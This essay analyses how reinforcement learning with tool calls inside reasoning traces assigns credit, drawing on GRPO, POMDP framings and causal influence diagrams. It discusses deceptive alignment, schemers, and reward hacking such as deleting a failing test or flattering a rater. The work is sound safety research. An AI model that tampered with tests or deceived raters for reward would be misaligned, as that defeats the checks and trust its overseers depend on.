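# Tool calls inside reasoning traces: does training still reward a single answer?

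## Background: how a model comes to call tools while it reasons

A large language model only produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The software around the model detects the request, runs the web search or program it describes, and adds the result to the text before the model continues. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, now make tool calls in the middle of that reasoning. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that score a model's attempts at a task and make the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

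Chat models learned under a simpler arrangement, and a good deal of thinking about which habits training can instil took that arrangement for granted.

### One prompt, one response, one score

In the standard recipe for a chat model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model receives a prompt and writes a response, and a second model, fitted to human judgements, scores the response. Together, the prompt, response and score make up a single-answer episode. The response may run to hundreds of tokens, and its opening shapes its ending, but the model writes all of it and receives nothing from outside between the prompt and the score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on long-range planning in trained agents, ends a "step" wherever a reward arrives or the environment sends back something the model could act on, so a whole chat response is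 one step.

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, found this reassuring. They feared deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own aims behaves well during training because doing so will serve those aims later. An episode with one step has no later steps to prepare for. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that earns an agent +1 reward in the current episode and -10 in the next. An agent that weighs only the current episode presses it, while one that holds back gives up reward now for more reward later, as deception requires. In the discussion of *Non-myopia stories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor says that many people expect this short-sightedness, or myopia, by default, since training doesn't reward a model for what happens after an episode ends. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely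 by Default* lists optimization across episodes, or towards long-term goals, among four properties that deceptive alignment needs.

The argument was never conclusive. *Open Problems with Myopia* itself warns that myopic training, in which no action earns reward for its effects on later steps, need not produce a myopic model. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith gives the example of a model that collects gold coins and gets its reward after ten minutes. The goals "as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "as many coins as possible, ever" can earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not determine which one the model acquires.

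Carlsmith also distinguishes the span that designers call an episode from the span over which training actually pushes a model to optimize, which can differ. Suppose that each day an agent can either take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent, and that the designers call each day an episode. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which simple policy-gradient methods, the family that most language-model training belongs to, learned to take the +1. Q-learning, a different algorithm, sometimes learned to give the +10, even though it too nominally ignored later episodes. The reassurance about incentives therefore looks fairly sound for chat models, but it doesn't cover everything a model might end up pursuing. It also leaves plenty of room for bad behaviour within a single answer, such as flattery that pleases the rater.

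Much also depends on how light the training is. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls it implausible that bigger networks, pretraining and light RLHF would together produce a schemer, meaning a model that plays along in training to gain power later. A reader asked in reply about very long training in rich environments that reward outcomes, continued until the model learns to pursue outcomes in general. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* expresses disappointment that laboratories did not stay with language modelling plus some fine-tuning for helpfulness, and takes OpenAI's o1 and o3 as a sign that reinforcement learning had become a way of building capability.

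### A final answer that a program can check

Reasoning models came from a change in the scoring rule used in training. Given a mathematics problem with a known solution, the model writes a reasoning trace, the text in which it works towards an answer, and then the answer. A short program compares that answer with the stored one and gives, say, +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it scores only the answer, not the reasoning. The model may write many thousands of tokens before it answers, but this is still a single-answer episode because the model wrote all of them.

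A tool call breaks that condition. Here is an invented trace for the question "In what year did the architect of the Sydney Opera House win the Pritzker Prize?"

| Line | What happens | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning | The architect was Jørn Utzon. The year of the prize is uncertain, so a search is worthwhile. | Model |
| 2 | Search request | Jørn Utzon Pritzker Prize year | Model |
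| 3 | Pause | No text. Generation stops while the search runs. | Surrounding software |
| 4 | Returned passage | Utzon received the Pritzker Architecture Prize in 2003. | Search tool |
| 5 | More reasoning | The passage names the right person and the right prize. | Model |
| 6 | Answer | 2003 | Model |
| 7 | Score | +1, because the answer matches the stored one | Checking program |

Line 2 is an interleaved tool call, and line 4 is an observation, which is what the tool returns. The model wrote lines 5 and 6 with line 4 in its context, and the wording of line 2 determined what line 4 contained. A vaguer query, such as "Sydney Opera House history", might have returned a passage about the building's opening in 1973, and the model would have had only that passage to use in the rest of the trace. *Tool Use & Function Calling*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, shows a similar trace with code instead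 of a search. The model writes a short program for the fiftieth Fibonacci number inside its reasoning, the output (12586269025) appears below the program, and the answer repeats it.

The software running the model handles all connections to tools. When the model writes the marker that closes a tool call, the software pauses generation, runs the call, appends the result and resumes generation.

### From scores to updates

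Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes this kind of training as alternating between two steps. The developer's software first collects rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, including all tool calls and observations. It then uses the rollouts to update the model. The most common way to compute the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt.

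Suppose that the model attempts the Utzon question four times. One attempt is the trace above. Another skips the search and gives a wrong year from memory. Another searches for the opera house and answers 1973. The last hits its length limit without an answer. The scores are +1, −1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.5. GRPO takes that average as the baseline, and a rollout's advantage is the amount by which its score beats the baseline:

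Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

The successful rollout therefore has an advantage of +1.5, and each of the others has −0.5. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, about 0.87 here, giving roughly +1.73 and −0.58. If all four rollouts had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question in that round.

The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage, lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, and limits how much a single batch can change the model. In plain GRPO, every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so the search request on line 2 gets the same +1.5 as the answer on line 6, even though the checking program did not evaluate the request.

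Developers mask tool output, so line 4 does not contribute to the update. Lambert explains in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that the model must not learn to predict the external system. The masked passage stays in the text, where it affects the probability of every token that follows. Training still adjusts how the model generates the query that fetched the passage and the reasoning that came after it.

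Developers have begun to replace GRPO for very long tasks. Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, went back to PPO, an older method in which a second network, the critic, estimates the advantage at each token. Their software summarizes long rollouts along the way and cuts them into pieces. Attempts at the same prompt therefore yield different numbers of pieces, of very different lengths, which made it awkward to compare them as a group, as GRPO does.

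### Tools that read and tools that change things

Search over a fixed collection of documents is a read-only tool, since it returns information without changing anything. File editors and terminals are state-changing tools because they can alter the environment state. This state consists of the facts outside the model's own text that later observations or the reward depend on, such as the files in a folder or the entries in a database.

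OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, published in 2025, combines both kinds of call in one procedure. An agent that handles refunds for a shop calls four functions in order. `order_status_check` and `refund_policy_check` look up information, while `refund_create` and `user_notify` take actions, creating a refund and telling the customer about it. The guide also suggests telling a coding agent to check that a directory exists before making files there, to guard against calls in the wrong order. Order doesn't matter for two searches over a fixed collection, because each query returns the same passages whichever runs first.

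A read-only call can change only the text in the model's context. A state-changing call can also change what later calls return, and sometimes what the checking program finds. For example, a checker that runs the tests in a folder will run whatever tests the model has left there. If training does teach models to act on their surroundings for the sake of a later reward, experiments with search alone can reveal little about it, because only state-changing tools let a model change those surroundings.

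The distinction depends more on how a tool is used than on which tool it is. A code interpreter changes nothing of consequence when it prints a Fibonacci number, but it can also delete a file. A model may also write to a memory in one step and read it in another. Although this memory resembles a notebook, Wolfe rightly counts it as part of the environment, because its contents persist and the model can change them.

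The distinction causes a practical problem for developers. Training runs several rollouts of the same task in parallel, and if they shared a file system, an edit in one could break another. Each rollout therefore gets its own copy of the environment, usually in a container, which is an isolated space on a computer with its own files. As a result, the model's changes to its files matter for training only until the rollout ends.

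### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Models first learned to mix reasoning and tool calls from prompts and examples. ReAct, which Yao and colleagues posted in October 2022, had a model alternate between reasoning about a task and acting on it, with each result available to the next piece of reasoning. According to Lambert, researchers had until then treated reasoning and acting as separate subjects. Toolformer, by Schick and colleagues (2023), trained a model to use a calculator, a question-answering system, two search engines, a translator and a calendar without human demonstrations. The model inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, software ran them, and the researchers kept only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on those examples, without scoring whether it completed a task. Later systems often imitated traces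 from a stronger model. The developers of one training method complained that this confines the learner to the patterns of tool use it is shown.

The public turning point came on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced its models o3 and o4-mini. The company stated that it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how to use tools and "when to use them". Its example was a question about summer energy use in California compared with the year before. The model can search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result, and search again if the first results fall short. The system card that OpenAI (2025) released the same day places these tool calls inside the chain of thought, OpenAI's name for the reasoning trace. OpenAI's guide for developers adds that, in training, the reasoning persisted from one tool call to the next within a turn. The announcement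 is good evidence that reinforcement learning shaped the choice of tools, but it does not describe the reward, so it cannot show that a score for the final answer alone produced this behaviour.

By 2026, models were being trained on tasks that took far more than a search or two. TMax, an open recipe for training models to work in a terminal, rewards only outcomes. It uses about 14,600 synthetic environments, with tasks ranging from a single command to workflows of 30 to 60 steps. Training Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, used 51,219,741 sandboxes (disposable, isolated computers). Some had imitation Gmail, Notion and Slack services, and one rollout could include thousands of tool calls. Lambert, who describes both projects, points to a chart in the K3 report that shows the average number of steps per task rising with the amount of reinforcement learning. Lambert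 concludes that the model learned to make longer chains of calls without a prompt telling it to.

Wolfe notes that developers of agents often reward intermediate steps as well as the final outcome, because a single score at the end gives little guidance on a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that long tasks also carry risks, since persistence gives a model more chances to take unwanted actions. It reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running work after failures that the company's existing tests had missed.

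When the reward comes only at the end, it is still one number for one final result, as in the mathematics example, but it now covers a much longer rollout. Lambert estimates that this may be between a hundred thousand and a million tokens, many of them in requests that determined what the model saw next. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told Filan (2025) in an interview that the method removes the incentive to set up later rewards by not passing those rewards back to the current action. Ordinary training on rollouts with tool calls does pass them back, as it did to line 2 of the Utzon trace. That +1.5 might teach the model only to search whenever a question asks for a year. It might also teach the model, more generally, to choose earlier steps for their consequences, such as a query for what it will bring back or an edit for the situation it will create.

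## The decision problem with and without tool calls

The +1.5 on the search request in the Utzon trace may or may not count as a reward for acting ahead, depending partly on how the training problem is defined. Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. Researchers who train language models have defined "state" and "action" in three ways. One treats a whole rollout as a single action, which seems to exclude early steps that lead to reward later.

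### Three descriptions of one rollout

The simplest description treats the complete response as the action. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than 500 works, use it for conventional training on human preferences or checkable answers. The prompt is the only state, the horizon T (the number of actions in an episode) is 1, and the episode ends once the model has responded. Training tries to maximize

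J(θ) = E[r(a)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, a for the response, r(a) for its score, and E for the average over responses the model might write. The usual name for such a problem is a contextual bandit, after a gambler who picks one arm from a row of slot machines. The prompt is the context.

One can also treat each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action adds one token to it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets the reward to zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the transitions are deterministic. All the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

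For models with tools, Zhang and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes acting step by step in a world that the agent sees only in part. The world has a state sₜ, the model receives an observation oₜ = O(sₜ), and the next state comes from a probability distribution P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Text actions leave the outside state alone. Structured actions, which special markers set off from the rest of the output, either fetch information or modify the environment. The objective becomes

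J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues put γ below 1. In language-model training it is usually 1, according to Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. If the only reward is a score for the final result, the sum then has a single non-zero term, and the POMDP objective is the expected final score, just as in the bandit. The two descriptions disagree about what produces that score, and each leaves something out.

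| Description | The Utzon trace as described | What the description hides |
|---|---|---|
| One response, one action | A prompt, then everything up to "2003" as one choice | The passage came from a search tool, and the model wrote the rest after reading it |
| One token, one action | A text that grows by one token at a time | A whole passage arrives at once, and the model chose none of its words |
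| POMDP | A query, an observation and an answer | Whether the query could have changed anything outside the text |

The POMDP, in the last row, is the description that fits tool use best. Its structured actions include both read-only and state-changing calls, so a search for Utzon and a command that deletes a folder belong to the same category. Calling a training problem a POMDP therefore doesn't establish that the model can influence its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues write that the agent chooses its action from the current observation, but a language model conditions on everything in its context, including its earlier reasoning and tool results. A text action can therefore affect what happens outside the text. The reasoning on line 1 of the Utzon trace changed nothing in the world, but it led to the query on line 2.

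### Many steps with nothing outside them

When each token counts as a step, a 20,000-token reasoning trace without tool calls has 20,000 steps. Each state contains only the prompt and the tokens the model has generated so far, so anyone who has these can reconstruct it exactly. The reward also depends on a stored answer outside these states, but that answer stays fixed throughout the rollout and no token can reveal or change it, so we can treat it as part of the scoring rule.

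Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, argue that the standard set-up for training language models with reinforcement learning is a sequential decision problem only formally. Each state is just the sequence of past actions, and GRPO spreads the final score evenly over all tokens, so writing a whole response amounts to a single choice in a bandit problem. They show that with right-or-wrong scores, and under some simplifications, GRPO reduces to a kind of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to imitate its own correct responses and avoid its incorrect ones. On benchmarks that included GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), this simpler procedure performed about as well as GRPO.

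A tool call removes the first of those features because it adds text to the state that the model did not write and could not have predicted with certainty. The second feature remains under plain GRPO.

Early tokens in a tool-free trace also get credit for their consequences. If a model decides in its second sentence to try a proof by induction, and the proof works, the update makes that decision more likely. Training therefore gave credit for later effects before models used tools. A tool call adds a way for those effects to pass through something outside the text, and Farquhar and colleagues use the same distinction to define a step in the MONA work.

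### Why the tool's probabilities drop out

Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, work by estimating how the expected score would change if the parameters changed slightly. Let τ record everything that happens in a rollout, including outside states that the model never sees, and let hₜ be the text in the model's context when it begins action t. The objective is a sum over all possible rollouts, each weighted by its probability:

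J(θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) R(τ)

That probability is a product. The starting situation comes up with probability ρ(s₁). After that the model and the environment take turns:

p(τ; θ) = ρ(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the model's probability of an action, and P belongs to the environment. Differentiating J directly gives a sum over every possible rollout, which nobody can compute. Shen and colleagues use the standard way round this, the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the sum back into an average over rollouts that the model actually produces:

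∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ)]

Taking the logarithm also turns the product into a sum:

log p(τ; θ) = log ρ(s₁) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The parameters θ appear only in the middle term. A search engine's response to a given query doesn't depend on the weights of the model that sent it, so the derivatives of the other two terms are zero. This leaves

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ)]

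Each training step runs the model, scores the result, and shifts the log-probability of each of the model's actions in proportion to the score. Shen and colleagues derive this update for a fully observed process, but it also holds with hidden states, because their probabilities don't depend on θ either.

Although the last term drops out of the gradient, the environment still determines which rollouts occur and how they score. If someone deleted the page about Utzon from the collection, searching would earn +1 less often, and the average gradient would change even though the formula stayed the same. The result only means that developers can train against a search engine by running it, without knowing how it works inside. The last term would remain if the tool were a copy of the model in training, updated along with it, because P would then depend on θ.

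The same algebra justifies masking tool output. To compute an update, the software runs the model over the full text of a rollout, so it could also compute the probability the model assigns to the words of the returned passage. The formula does not include those probabilities. Shen and colleagues say that giving credit to tokens the model did not generate violates the derivation.

An action can't affect rewards that arrived before it, and Shen and colleagues prove that subtracting those rewards from the action's weight doesn't change the average gradient. The weight is then the reward-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that action onwards. If the only reward comes at the end, the reward-to-go is the final score for every action. Myopic training would instead weight each action by the reward that arrives at its own step, which is zero for every action before the answer.

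### What "bandit" does and doesn't mean

Several papers on training with tools still use bandit language. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) write that GRPO treats the prompt as the state and the entire rollout, including tool feedback, as one action, which makes the task a "simple bandit problem". In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for treating a whole trajectory as a single decision.

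Both papers have a fair complaint about credit, but a one-step algorithm can still teach multi-step behaviour. The probability of the "single action" is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its gradient is the same sum over actions as before, including the first query. The model also can't choose a whole rollout, because it can't choose what a search returns. The term "bandit" describes how the reward is assigned, with one score for the whole rollout.

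GRPO departs from the derived gradient by rescaling scores, limiting large changes, and averaging over tokens so that each token of a long rollout counts for less. None of these changes confines the credit to the last action. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) is consistent with this. Its theorem needs only the total return of each trajectory and can still model token-level information.

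### Two searches, one score

Suppose a question needs two searches, and the model can't write the second query until the first search succeeds. Each search succeeds with probability 0.8. If both succeed, the model answers correctly with probability 0.9. Otherwise it guesses, and is right with probability 0.2.

If the first search succeeds, a model that goes on to the second has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 chance of answering correctly. Its chance before the first search is therefore 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.648. A model that never makes the second search has to guess even if the first one succeeds, so its chance stays at 0.2 and the first search doesn't improve it.

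Between those extremes, let u be the probability that the model makes the first search, and v the probability that it makes the second after the first has succeeded. The expected score is

J = 0.2 + 0.448uv

and making the first search more likely raises J at a rate of 0.448v. If the model follows up one time in ten, the first search adds about 0.045 to its chance of success. If it always follows up, the first search adds 0.448. So the value of an early action depends on what the model has learned to do afterwards, and it changes during training even if the tool stays the same. When u and v are both close to zero, each slope is close to zero as well, and a model that would benefit greatly from learning both habits gets little push towards either.

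Under the myopic rule, the first search would receive no reward even at v = 1, unless someone scored the query directly. Ordinary outcome reward credits the first query for what it makes possible. Whether that creates an instrumental incentive to change anything depends on what the action can affect.

The difficulty in practice is noise. Of 1,000 rollouts from a model that always makes both searches when it can, about 648 end in a correct answer and 352 in a wrong one. The first search worked in 192 of the 352 failures. In 128 of these, the second search failed and the model guessed wrong, and in the other 64 the model had both results and still answered incorrectly. In a group with mixed scores, GRPO lowers the probability of the first query in all 192 of these rollouts. Of the successes, 72 were lucky guesses, 40 of them after a failed first search. Such errors average out over enough rollouts,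 provided that the model sometimes acts differently, so that the results of different actions can be compared.

Often every rollout in a group gets the same reward. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, ran groups of eight rollouts on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. In 25 groups every rollout failed, and in 14 every rollout succeeded. Those 39 groups contributed nothing to the gradient because all their rollouts had an advantage of zero. Unless developers filter such groups out, they also shrink the update from the rest of the batch, because the software averages over all rollouts.

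In a more drastic case, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to answer trivia questions in two turns, a Wikipedia search followed by an answer. GRPO with only an outcome reward finished with an exact-match score of 0, below the untrained model's 0.047. They then added rewards for the tool call and the search result. Merging these rewards into one score per rollout brought exact match to 0.335, and crediting them turn by turn brought it to 0.501. The rise from 0 to 0.335 is weak evidence about credit assignment, since the added rewards also contained new information about good searching. The rise from 0.335 to 0.501 is better evidence, because the rewards were the same and only their assignment to turns differed.

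The zero is consistent with the derivation, because the derivation concerns an average over rollouts and a finite sample can miss that average badly. A model that has stopped searching also no longer produces the rollouts that would correct the error. Other teams have trained search with a reward for the final answer alone, so the zero isn't the general rule. Finer credit could help, but the method Wei and colleagues tested needs many rollouts because it samples afresh at every turn. Eight samples per turn over five turns would take 8⁴ = 4,096 rollouts for one question.

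Ding and colleagues found a smaller benefit from treating each turn as its own action. With at most three turns in training, their method averaged 51.26 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 49.78 for GRPO. Finer credit isn't the only possible explanation, because the method also gives partial rewards to failed rollouts. It also discounts the final reward for earlier turns. With a factor of 0.9, for example, the first of three turns would receive 0.81 of that reward. This makes training slightly more short-sighted than plain GRPO, even though GRPO is the method described as a bandit.

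### Which rollouts a tool puts within reach

Tools also change which rollouts a model can produce in practice. A model's empirical support for a given prompt is the set of texts to which it gives a probability of at least some threshold ε, meaning those that sampling has a realistic chance of turning up. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that, for some ε above zero and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is a strict subset of that of a model with a tool.

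The proof has two halves. Anything the text-only model can write, the model with a tool can write as well, by never calling the tool. To show that the second set is larger, Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose solution requires the output of a random oracle. This is an idealized function that answers each new input with a random string of m bits, and gives the same string whenever the input recurs. (Cryptographers use it to stand in for hash functions such as SHA-256.) Let y* be a solution that contains the string. The model with the tool calls the oracle and receives it. The text-only model has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. As the two are otherwise the same model,

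Pr(y* without the tool) = Pr(y* with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

If the probability with the tool is 0.1 and the string has 20 bits, the probability without it is about one in ten million. A threshold of one in a million separates the two, and a longer string can make the gap arbitrarily large.

The oracle half of the argument is sound, but several of the surrounding assumptions are weaker than they look. Lin and Xu present the theorem as an escape from an "invisible leash", the result from earlier work that reinforcement learning on text alone can never discover a solution to which the starting model gives probability zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), in its current text, notes that the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every finite text some positive probability. So training doesn't change the exact support, and the leash, if there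 is one, depends on how rare a solution is. In the oracle case, 2⁻ᵐ is tiny but positive, so y* is in the text-only model's exact support too. The theorem still holds because it includes a threshold, but Lin and Xu's summary drops the threshold and is therefore incorrect.

The first half of the proof also has a gap, because a model usually calls its tool even when it could abstain. If it starts with a tool call half the time, every text-only solution becomes half as likely. A solution with a probability of 0.010 then falls to 0.005, below a threshold of 0.008. The theorem only has to hold for some threshold and some problems, so choosing them carefully can probably avoid this, but the inclusion may not hold for a particular pair of models.

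Whether the tool is deterministic matters less. In an appendix, Lin and Xu argue informally that a noisy search engine would do as well as an oracle, provided that the model was very unlikely to guess the results. The size of the expansion then depends on what the model already knows, so a model that remembers Utzon's prize gains little from looking it up.

Given enough tokens, a model could work out in text much of what a code interpreter returns. For such cases, Lin and Xu offer a second theorem, about length. They argue that for any token budget, there is a problem size beyond which a text-only model can't carry out a given algorithm within the budget, while a model with an interpreter can. A loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write as a program, and far more than ten million to work through in text. However, they count the prompt and the tool's output toward the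 budget, which undercuts some of their own examples. A system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, which fit the budget only if they are stored in a file. The result is convincing for problems whose statement and answer are both short.

Lin and Xu also tested the idea on competition mathematics, using problems from AIME, a competition for American school students, and Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 especially hard problems. They trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter and compared it with the text-only Qwen3-8B on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

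| Attempts (k) | AIME 2024, tool / text | AIME 2025, tool / text | Omni-MATH-512, tool / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% / 63.3% | 68.4% / 51.8% | 51.3% / 35.9% |
| 16 | 90.2% / 83.1% | 91.2% / 76.1% | 72.3% / 55.7% |
| 256 | 96.7% / 90.0% | 96.7% / 86.7% | 82.0% / 68.4% |

The AIME sets have 30 problems each, so the gaps at 256 attempts are only two problems on one set and three on the other. Omni-MATH-512 is larger and provides stronger evidence. Within 256 attempts, only the model with the interpreter solved 15.4% of the problems in that set, and only the text-only model solved another 1.8%. The interpreter model's advantage also extended to problems poorly suited to a program. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well standard computation could solve each problem, and the gap at 256 attempts was still about 9% among the least computational.

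The theorem compares one model with and without a tool, but this experiment compares a model that went through a particular reinforcement learning run with one that did not. With a single attempt, some of the gap surely comes from the training. With 256 attempts, the comparison is fairer, because text-only reinforcement learning tends not to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues found, for example, that ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved in thousands of attempts, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The experiment did not give an interpreter to the model that skipped the run. Later experiments come closer to separating the effects of training and tool use with PASS@(k,T), a measure that varies the number of rounds of tool use as well as the number of attempts.

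Even a flawless version of the theorem would only establish which rollouts a model can reach, while reward determines which ones become common. In the two-search example, the model can always reach the rollout with both searches, but if it rarely makes either search, it gets almost no training signal towards that rollout.

When Lin and Xu rewarded their model for correct answers, it made its first code call about 4,000 tokens into a response on AIME 2025 and ran code 1.3 times per problem. To encourage earlier calls, they first added a bonus to the reward, but training became unstable. Whenever all eight attempts at a problem were correct, the reward for correctness cancelled out, so only the bonus determined the advantage, and about half of the correct responses were penalized. They then added a small, capped bonus to the advantage itself. The first call moved to about 1,000 tokens, the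 number of code runs rose to 3.3 per problem, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both versions started from the same model and used the same interpreter, so the same rollouts were possible in both.

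## When training gives a reason to influence the environment

Outcome reward credits both an early search and an early file edit for what they make possible later, but only the edit changes anything outside the model's context. Causal influence diagrams, a way of drawing decision problems, make this difference precise.

### Paths from an action to the reward

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (here, the reward) and everything else. An arrow means one node directly affects another. An arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

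One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. If emotional users click more predictably, the system can gain by making users emotional.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

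where both averages are conditional on what the agent observes. U is the reward when the agent acts optimally. U_{X_d} is the reward when the agent still acts optimally but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d.

Suppose an agent can repair a broken program or leave it alone. A test passes with probability 0.9 after a repair and 0.2 otherwise. Passing gives a reward of 1, and making an edit subtracts 0.05. Repairing is optimal, with an expected reward of 0.85. If the agent still incurred the penalty for editing but the files did not change, the expected reward would drop to 0.15, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the files. Both expected rewards include the penalty, so the gap of 0.7 reflects only what the edit achieves through the files.

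For a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. Without a path, the decision can't affect the reward through X, whatever the numbers are. Finding a path means only that some set of numbers that fits the diagram would produce the incentive. The path would still be there if the repair made no difference to the test, and, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

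### A text answer, a search and a file edit

Three kinds of action give three different paths:

- Text answer: answer → comparison with the stored answer → reward
- Search: query → returned passage → answer → reward
- File edit: edit → files in the folder → test result → reward

When a program checks a model's text answer, only the comparison lies on the path between the model's decision and its reward, so the model has an incentive to make its answer match but not to influence anything else. If a person scores the answer, the rater's beliefs also lie on that path, and the model can influence them through flattery. If people act on the answer before it is scored, the answer can also affect the outcome it is scored against. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could help cause the failure and would then count as correct. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams.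 Part I* (2019) applied the path criterion to question-answering systems and reproduced earlier findings about which uses of them create bad incentives.

The important concept for the search is value of information, which a variable has if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. Suppose the decision is how to answer the Utzon question, and the model remembers the right year 40% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, seeing the year raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 1, so its value of information is 0.6. The definition covers only variables that the decision can't affect, because seeing a consequence of a decision before making it would create a loop. The year of the prize qualifies because no answer can change it.

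Read literally, the theorem also allows a control incentive on the returned passage, because the passage lies between the query and the reward. That is correct but fairly harmless, since the model controls only which text enters its own context. The documents in the collection also affect the passage, and through it the reward, but no arrow runs from the query to the documents. Everitt and colleagues have a separate term, value of control, for variables that an agent would benefit from setting whether or not it can. The model would score better with a better collection, but it can't improve the collection with a read-only tool. Letting the model edit the collection would add the missing arrow, and the documents would then admit an instrumental control incentive too.

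A file editor has that arrow from the start. The files lie on the path from the model's edit to the reward, so the model can have a reason to change them. The developer wants this when the program needs a repair. If the tests are in the same folder, though, a second path runs from the edit through the tests to the reward. The criterion applies equally to both paths, because repairing the program and deleting the failing test both control something that leads to reward.

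To remove the unwanted incentive, the developer has to cut the second path. Everitt and colleagues do this for the recommender by changing its reward from actual clicks to the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the original user. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for choosing suitable posts. The equivalent for a coding task is a checker that runs its own clean copy of the tests. This works only if the diagram matches the software. If the submitted program can access the checker while it runs, the diagram is missing a path.

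The definition also leaves out side effects. A model that fills a disk with log files while it repairs a program may have no control incentive on the disk, because a full disk does not increase its reward.

### Later decisions on the path

The theorem covers one decision, but a rollout with tool calls contains many. Even in the simple search, the path runs through the answer, which is a second decision. Everitt and colleagues mention an established workaround, which is to fix a policy for the later decisions and treat them as ordinary nodes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes existing work on incentives as limited to one agent making one decision, and expresses the hope that a more general kind of diagram will extend it.

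Whether an early action has an instrumental purpose can depend on the model's later policy, so the question makes little sense unless that policy is specified. In the earlier example with two searches, the first search raised the expected score by 0.448v, where v was the probability that the model followed it up. If v is zero, the model gains nothing by controlling the first result, even though the diagram still contains a path.

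Each policy-gradient update likewise treats the model's current behaviour at later steps as fixed. But control incentives are defined for optimal policies, while training moves in small steps from a policy that may be far from optimal. If a model has practically no chance of trying to delete a test, no rollout will contain the deletion and no update will strengthen it, even if the diagram allows it.

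The framework also permits treating the choice of a whole policy as the single decision. The theorem then applies directly, and every outside variable through which the policy affects the reward lies on a path from that decision to the reward. However, the diagram no longer shows which step in the rollout has the incentive. The bandit description of a rollout has the same drawback.

### Where the episode ends

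A path matters to training only if its final reward affects an update to the model. In a report on scheming AIs, Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action within which consequences can influence training. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, since no update responds to anything after training ends. Carlsmith calls the unit that designers treat as an episode, such as a game of chess, the "intuitive episode", which may not match the incentivized one.

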